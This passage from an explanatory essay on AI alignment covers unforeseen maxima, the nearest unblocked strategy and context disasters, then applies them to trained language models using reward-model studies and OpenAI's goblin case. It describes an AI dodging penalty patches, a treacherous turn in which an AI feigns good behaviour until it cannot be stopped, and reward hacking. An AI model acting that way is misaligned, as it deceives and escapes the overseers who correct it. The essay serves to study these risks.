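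Some unforeseen maxima may still fall outside Bostrom's category. He counted perverse instantiation among the "malignant" failures, and *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to his book, describes malignant failures as those that involve human extinction. An AI that finds a higher-scoring option and only wastes most of the good it could have done does not fit that description.

The claim that edge instantiation is a special case of unforeseen maximum is less secure. An unforeseen maximum need not be bizarre. Wolf-Brenner mentions an AI that improves schoolchildren's grades by giving them the answers to the next test. Designers thinking about better teaching could miss this option and would hate it, but every teacher has seen it before. The example is consistent with the claim, since it shows only that unforeseen maximum is the broader category.

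An extreme that the designers expected is harder to classify. Sometimes it isn't a failure, as when an engineer asks for the lightest bracket that will carry a load and gets the thin walls she expected and wanted. But if designers know that their objective favors molecular smiley faces and run the AI anyway because they believe they can switch it off, the maximum is still bizarre, though not unforeseen. Taken literally, the definitions make extreme maxima and unforeseen maxima overlapping classes, neither of which contains the other.

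An unforeseen maximum differs from an edge instantiation because "unforeseen" describes the designers. A critic can end an unforeseen maximum by telling them about it, but the option remains an extreme until somebody changes the objective or the AI's options. A reader of Arbital asked whether an unforeseen maximum is simply an edge instantiation whose extreme option scores much higher than anything the programmers had in mind. The size of the gap doesn't matter, though, since the broom floods the workshop for 0.0009 points. In practice the two often coincide, because people tend to miss bizarre options.

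Arbital's *Context disaster* instead classifies edge instantiation as a special case of Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of a search for the highest values of $U$ to find places where $U$ overestimates $V$. That classification fits better because it doesn't depend on what anyone foresaw.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Designers who find a bad maximum in time will probably try to forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that the AI may then adopt the closest substitute that the ban doesn't cover. In the example there, an AI has the goal of human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes smarter, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI does so. The story then continues as follows, slightly condensed:

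| The programmers penalize | The AI then plans to |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give people cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on a list | Invent a drug that isn't on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Build a separate machine that gives people heroin |
| Machines forcing heroin on people | Pay humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertise heroin to volunteers |
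| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Help landladies with the garbage again |

All seems well until the AI becomes too capable for the programmers to edit. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

Banning an option doesn't remove the reason it scored well. In the earlier table of policies, if the designers ban the euphoric drug, another drug that works 1 percent less well would still produce 495 billion smiles a day. The AI will return to curing diseases only when the designers have blocked every option that scores higher.

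A limit on a quantity can fail in the same way. If Mickey forbids the broom to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the broom can use those 50 kilograms to build other agents that flood the workshop.

Arbital gives three preconditions for this pattern:

1. The AI chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which a similar option can meet the same criterion.
2. The domain is so rich that designers can't be sure they have described all the nearby options.
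3. The designers can't give the AI an exact definition of value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition. If designers forbid a program to play in the center, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is an equal substitute. The center lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three, and a side square on two. Chess has too many possibilities to check this way, but it doesn't meet the third condition. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't have to keep correcting its measure of a good position.

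Neither way of avoiding the difficulty works for most real problems. "Poisonous" is a single word, but no simple chemical rule separates the molecules that poison people from those that don't. A ban that takes one sentence in English can therefore be very hard to state precisely.

*Optimized Diet* includes a story of a failed patch, which it presents as possibly true. George Dantzig, a pioneer of linear programming, used a computer to optimize his own diet, and it recommended several liters of vinegar a day. He removed vinegar from the input, and the computer recommended about 200 bouillon cubes. Bouillon is not very similar to vinegar, so the story is a better example of a second extreme than of a near substitute.

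Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko is a better case. While designing fleets for a naval war game, it found that it could use warships as fuel tenders, the ships that had to stay out of the battle. These warships could then trade places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow these exchanges, but according to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

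These cases make the pattern plausible in systems that people keep patching. But Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted on Arbital that anyone would build an advanced AI that way.

### Context disaster

In the heroin story, the AI is harmless for as long as it lacks better options. A context disaster is the general case, in which a system behaves well with few options and badly once it gains more. Let $\Pi_1$ be the policies open to the AI during development and $\Pi_2$ the wider set it can search later, and let $V = 0$ represent the value of never running the AI. Leaving aside differences between what the AI and its programmers believe, the conditions are

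$$\mathbb{E}\big[V \mid \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]\big] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[V \mid \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_2} \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]\big] < 0.$$

In a context disaster, the policy the AI ranks highest does good when it chooses from a small set but harm when it chooses from a larger one. According to Arbital, this is "isomorphic" to an unforeseen maximum, except that the smaller set is what the AI could do during development rather than what the designers imagined. The match is imperfect because a context disaster must leave people worse off than if they had never run the AI, while an unforeseen maximum may only waste most of the benefit.

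The change in the AI's set of options matters because designers can now point to test results. Those results may be accurate, but they cover only the options the AI had when tested. As Yudkowsky warned Hibbard in 2003, a flawed design can appear to work while the AI is weak.

Context disasters also include what Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Here the AI works out that its programmers would edit its objective if it gave anyone heroin, so it behaves as they wish until they can no longer stop it. This calls for different precautions. Designers can learn something about an AI that only lacks options by giving it more of them in a safe setting, but an AI that is behaving well until it can't be stopped will also pass that test. Danaher objected that, on this view, no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn.

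Yudkowsky accepted that short-term behavior can't show whether an AI is deceptive. A con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday will gladly hand out five-dollar bills on Tuesday, just as an honest donor would. He thought the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as monitoring that catches the AI's first intention to hide its thoughts.

Arbital gives two reasons for distinguishing unforeseen maxima from context disasters. Designers can be wrong about a maximum before they have built or observed anything. Schmidhuber, for example, recommended compression without any record of good behavior to rely on. A context disaster can also happen to an AI that acquired its decision criterion through training, even if no designer wrote down an objective or had a particular maximum in mind.

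## Do the premises hold for AI systems that are trained?

The argument so far concerns an AI built to maximize an objective its designers wrote, but developers now mostly train their systems. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce answers like those the reward model scored highly.

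The reward model takes the place of the objective $U$, but nobody wrote the reward model down, and the language model does not necessarily pursue a high score once training ends. The four premises therefore need new support for trained systems.

### Premise 1: a wider search

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces. If a model has a one in $10^{30}$ chance of writing some answer, it will never produce that answer during training, however well the answer would score. A model that has learned from human text also starts out writing roughly what a person might write, so its developers could reasonably hope to have thought of most of what it will try.

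But training can build up an unusual habit in small steps, because each reward makes the next instance more likely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Mentions of these creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI staff noticed that most were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

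OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward meant to encourage a playful style. When staff compared answers to the same task with and without the two words, they found that the reward unintentionally scored answers mentioning the creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

The case supports premise 1, since ChatGPT learned a way to score well that its developers had not considered. It doesn't show that this was the maximum, because OpenAI compared two kinds of answer and did not look for the highest-scoring one, and ChatGPT never came close to answering everything with goblins. The result also wasn't far worse by the designers' values, since the company called a single goblin harmless, "even charming".

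Designers usually let an AI search everything except a list of forbidden options. To address premise 1, Arbital instead recommends conservative concepts, which cover only things very similar to approved examples, and a search that stays inside an approved set of policies. In the earlier table of smile-producing policies, an approved list containing only jokes and cures would exclude molecular smiley faces even if no designer had imagined them.

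The same list would exclude ending poverty, a surprise that would have delighted everyone. A Go program restricted to moves that strong players usually consider would never have played Move 37. Approved lists would also have done little about the goblins, because the problem was how often the word "goblin" appeared, and any sensible list would include such an ordinary English word.

### Premise 2: taking the maximum

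Christiano raised his doubts about penalty patches in a comment on Arbital, as part of a broader objection. He agreed that an AI built to maximize something minus a few improvised penalties "looks totally doomed". He thought that people who want something they can't define explicitly will have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. He therefore read Yudkowsky's list of difficulties as an argument against one way of building AI, and suspected that many researchers who dismissed the difficulties meant much the same thing.

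Yudkowsky had trouble finding a point on which he and Christiano disagreed. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether advanced AIs will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Yudkowsky thought they would. He expected Christiano to say no and to cite approval-directed agents, Christiano's proposal for an AI that takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these agents would also turn out to maximize once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

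He had a point, because "most highly" already describes a maximum. But the approval-directed agent maximizes a rating of its next action rather than a score for everything that might follow, and an overseer may be able to inspect that action. That leaves less room for an unforeseen option, though an action can still look better to the overseer than it is.

Current training methods give Christiano some support. Developers often subtract a penalty when a language model's answers drift away from those of the model they started with. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, $R(y)$ the reward model's score for it, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If training worked perfectly, the new probability would be

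$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The trained model gives each answer with a probability that depends on both the answer's score and how likely it was to begin with, so it doesn't always give the top-scoring answer.

Suppose that a bizarre answer scores 5 points more than a good one, but the starting model was $10^{30}$ times less likely to give it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the higher score multiplies the bizarre answer's relative odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and the good answer remains nearly 200 million times likelier. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, and the bizarre answer becomes 27 trillion times likelier than the good one. These numbers are invented, and real training would also have to come across the bizarre answer at some point. But the example shows that premise 2 is a matter of degree, and that a modest change in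 a setting can change which answer the system favors.

Researchers saw the milder version of this years ago. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reviews older studies in which prolonged training against a reward model made a language model's output worse.

Mild optimization, the remedy aimed at premise 2, means not pushing all the way to the maximum. The best-known version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the policies a competent person might choose and how often. It ranks these policies by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and draws one at random from that fraction, using the original proportions. No policy can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it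 was:

$$P_q(\pi) \le \frac{1}{q}\, P_{\text{base}}(\pi).$$

With $q = 0.01$, a disastrous policy that a person would choose one time in a million comes up at most one time in 10,000. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know which policy is disastrous. But the same limit applies to good moves that people rarely play. A quantilizer based on AlphaGo's estimate of human play would have found Move 37 at most one time in 100. The risk of disaster also accumulates, so a one in 10,000 chance per choice becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent choices.

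Arbital warns that mild optimization isn't enough on its own, because a policy can score adequately on the objective and still be bad by the designers' values. A quantilizer is about as safe as its base distribution allows. Arbital therefore suggests combining mild optimization with limited tasks. For a limited task, designers have to specify only the values relevant to one job, and the AI can search a smaller set of policies.

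Imitation goes further by removing the search for good outcomes. The AI instead tries to match what a particular person would do next. In 2018, Yudkowsky wrote that exact imitation of humans could avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. Language models begin as imitators of this kind, but developers then add reinforcement learning because they want more than imitation provides.

### Premise 3: what a learned objective leaves out

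Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made the most direct case against premise 3. He said that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated two problems as hard, first producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as a person does, and then getting an AI to pursue what that function recommends. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came close to solving the first problem, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible written judgment. On this view, the complexity of value only shows that an AI has to learn human values, because nobody can write them all down.

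Barnett's historical evidence was about when AI would learn to understand people. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised another person's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, AI would have learned to understand people too late to help with alignment, but it learned much earlier. Barnett did not say that GPT-4 cared about its verdicts, or that Yudkowsky had expected AIs to misunderstand people.

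Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments well. In his view, complexity matters because all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. Barnett objected, with some justification, that this answered a claim he had explicitly disowned. He was talking about a function that developers can use, whatever the AI prefers.

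Another participant objected that a program could just as well phone a random person and ask them what was good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. But a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas an AI could consult a language model at every step.

Barnett's argument weakens premise 3. A developer today has no reason to reward smiles alone, since a language model can quickly list what that objective leaves out. But Barnett's standard was agreement with an average person, and Soares answered that ordinary people cannot directly name a goal that is safe to optimize very hard either.

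Suppose a trained scoring model rates one outcome in a million as the best possible when it is actually terrible. A test of 1,000 random outcomes has a 99.9 percent chance of including none of these errors. A search through a billion outcomes will include about 1,000 of them and, if they score above everything else, will select one. This is why Arbital warns that a large, complicated learned objective may still have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, especially after the AI becomes more capable.

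In an earlier discussion of Barnett's idea, one commenter imagined a powerful AI that optimized the world for a language model's approval. The commenter predicted that the AI would convert the Earth into "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of text that made older GPT models malfunction.

#### What reward models score highest

Christian and colleagues tested something similar on a small scale, using words instead of planets. They chose ten open-source reward models that had done well on a standard benchmark. They used each model to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and these models have vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Because the researchers tried every token, they found the true maximum for each model.

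For a small model based on Google's Gemma 2, the highest-scoring answer was "LOVE", at 4.56. For one based on Meta's Llama 3.2, it was "freedom". An optimist about learned objectives would have predicted something like this. A full search of a learned objective, covering over a hundred thousand possible answers, ended on one that most people would accept.

The results were less reassuring when the researchers changed the options to more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had also ranked. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first, one put "Sports bra" first, and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. These are also true maxima over a fixed list, and it seems unlikely that anyone foresaw "Sports bra". Some errors were more serious. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and, on average, 6,591st in the models'. Christian and colleagues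 suspect that, in examples meant to teach harmlessness, such groups appear mostly in answers that people rejected.

Nobody can score every longer answer, so the researchers looked for high-scoring ones with a search that repeatedly swaps one token for another to raise the score. For the original question, the search found the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a period after it, which scored 9.4, about twice as much as "LOVE". When the researchers asked for the best thing ever without the one-word limit, it found an ungrammatical string about "authentic Love" that ended with "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. For the worst thing ever, one high-scoring answer began with "PHD HERE" and ended with "This famous response WINS!"

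This search can stop at a local peak, so its best result may not be the maximum. But it shows that strange answers can score far above the best single words. These answers are poor but not sinister, and several are recognizably about love. The most worrying one includes a boast about a doctorate, which seems to earn it a high score even though it doesn't answer the question.

These results help with an older dispute about whether AI systems can learn human values. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, pointed out that AI systems had learned from examples to draw convincing human faces, although nobody could write down exactly what a face looks like. Perhaps they could learn human values equally well. The usual reply is that an image generator draws typical faces rather than searching for the image a face detector would score highest, which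 might not look like a face at all. Both points seem right. A system can learn a concept very well for ordinary cases and still give its highest score to something odd, so the danger from premise 3 depends on how hard the system searches (premise 2).

Grace has also questioned the fragility of value. The standard examples leave out one whole ingredient of value, such as consciousness or the dislike of endless repetition. A learned objective might instead get many things slightly wrong, and it is much less clear that these small errors would lose most of what people value.

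#### The 2025 version of the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for trained systems in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their version doesn't require designers to have chosen a bad objective. The fourth chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For" (*Resources for Chapter 4*). Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book relies on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but it produced people who want sex and sweet food. Once people had more options, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Similarly, training may leave an AI with drives that only happened to accompany high scores, and a more capable AI may satisfy them in ways its developers never imagined.

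In the definition's terms, the $U$ that matters is now whatever the AI ended up pursuing. Its developers can't inspect this $U$ for bad maxima, because they don't know what it is. A perfect reward model wouldn't solve this, so Barnett's argument doesn't work against this version of the problem.

The goblins offer a little evidence for it. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of the creatures also became more common without that setting, by nearly the same proportion. The developers wanted a local habit, but training produced a general one. This was only a verbal habit, though, so it is weak evidence about whether training produces goals.

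One reply is that an AI trained on human writing would surely come to care about people at least a little. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers this on a web page titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* The authors grant that the idea of free people getting what they want appears in the training text, and that humans grow attached to all sorts of ideas they encounter. But they mostly guess that AIs won't pick up preferences this way, and they call caring about people in the right way "a narrow target". Soares concluded on the podcast that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

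The analogy with evolution is the weakest part. Christiano argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a closer comparison, because developers, like breeders, watch the results and select for what they want. Nobody did this when humans evolved. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness, humans would quite plausibly be friendly in most situations they now face. Christiano thought this would eventually break down, but only at abilities far beyond the human level.

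The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, questions whether alien motives would lead to disaster. He agrees that they make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation. But he thinks the task is to get safe behavior in the situations that AIs will actually meet, starting with the first one in which a mistake would be catastrophic. An AI could have alien motives and still behave safely in those situations. This requires less than giving an AI values that remain good when maximized, though developers would need to know which situations are coming.

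### Premise 4: catching the problem in time

OpenAI's account fairly shows what correction can and can't do at present. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a falling test score. Users' complaints about the chatbot's overfamiliar tone prompted the first investigation, in November 2025. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked to include them, but the numbers did not look alarming. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality the following March, then removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Its testers noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them.

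People caught the problem and nobody was hurt, but it took months to trace the cause, and the habit survived into the next model. People caught it because a goblin is easy to see. A reward that slightly favored flattery or false confidence might have lasted longer, since fewer users would have complained.

A commenter on *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) suggested, more hopefully, that developers may have to solve reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, before they can make AI extremely capable. A coding model that games its tests is a bad product, and its developer loses money until it is fixed. The commenter leaned toward this view but thought it would take a lot of work to check. The commercial incentive is real, but it only covers failures that customers or developers notice. It does not protect against an AI that behaves well until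 it gains better options.

Under the full remedy Arbital describes, the AI would keep checking new kinds of plans with its users, hide nothing from its programmers, and let them change its objective. Even the heroin story might then end without a disaster. Yudkowsky wouldn't want to depend on this, because all of it has to keep working as the AI becomes more capable.

Developers could also search for bad maxima before they train on a reward model, as Christian and colleagues did with theirs. A program that tries every token includes the strange ones, so the search doesn't depend on someone imagining the bad option, as Schmidhuber and Hibbard failed to do. But the search can be complete only for very short answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion answers of two tokens and about $10^{51}$ answers of ten.
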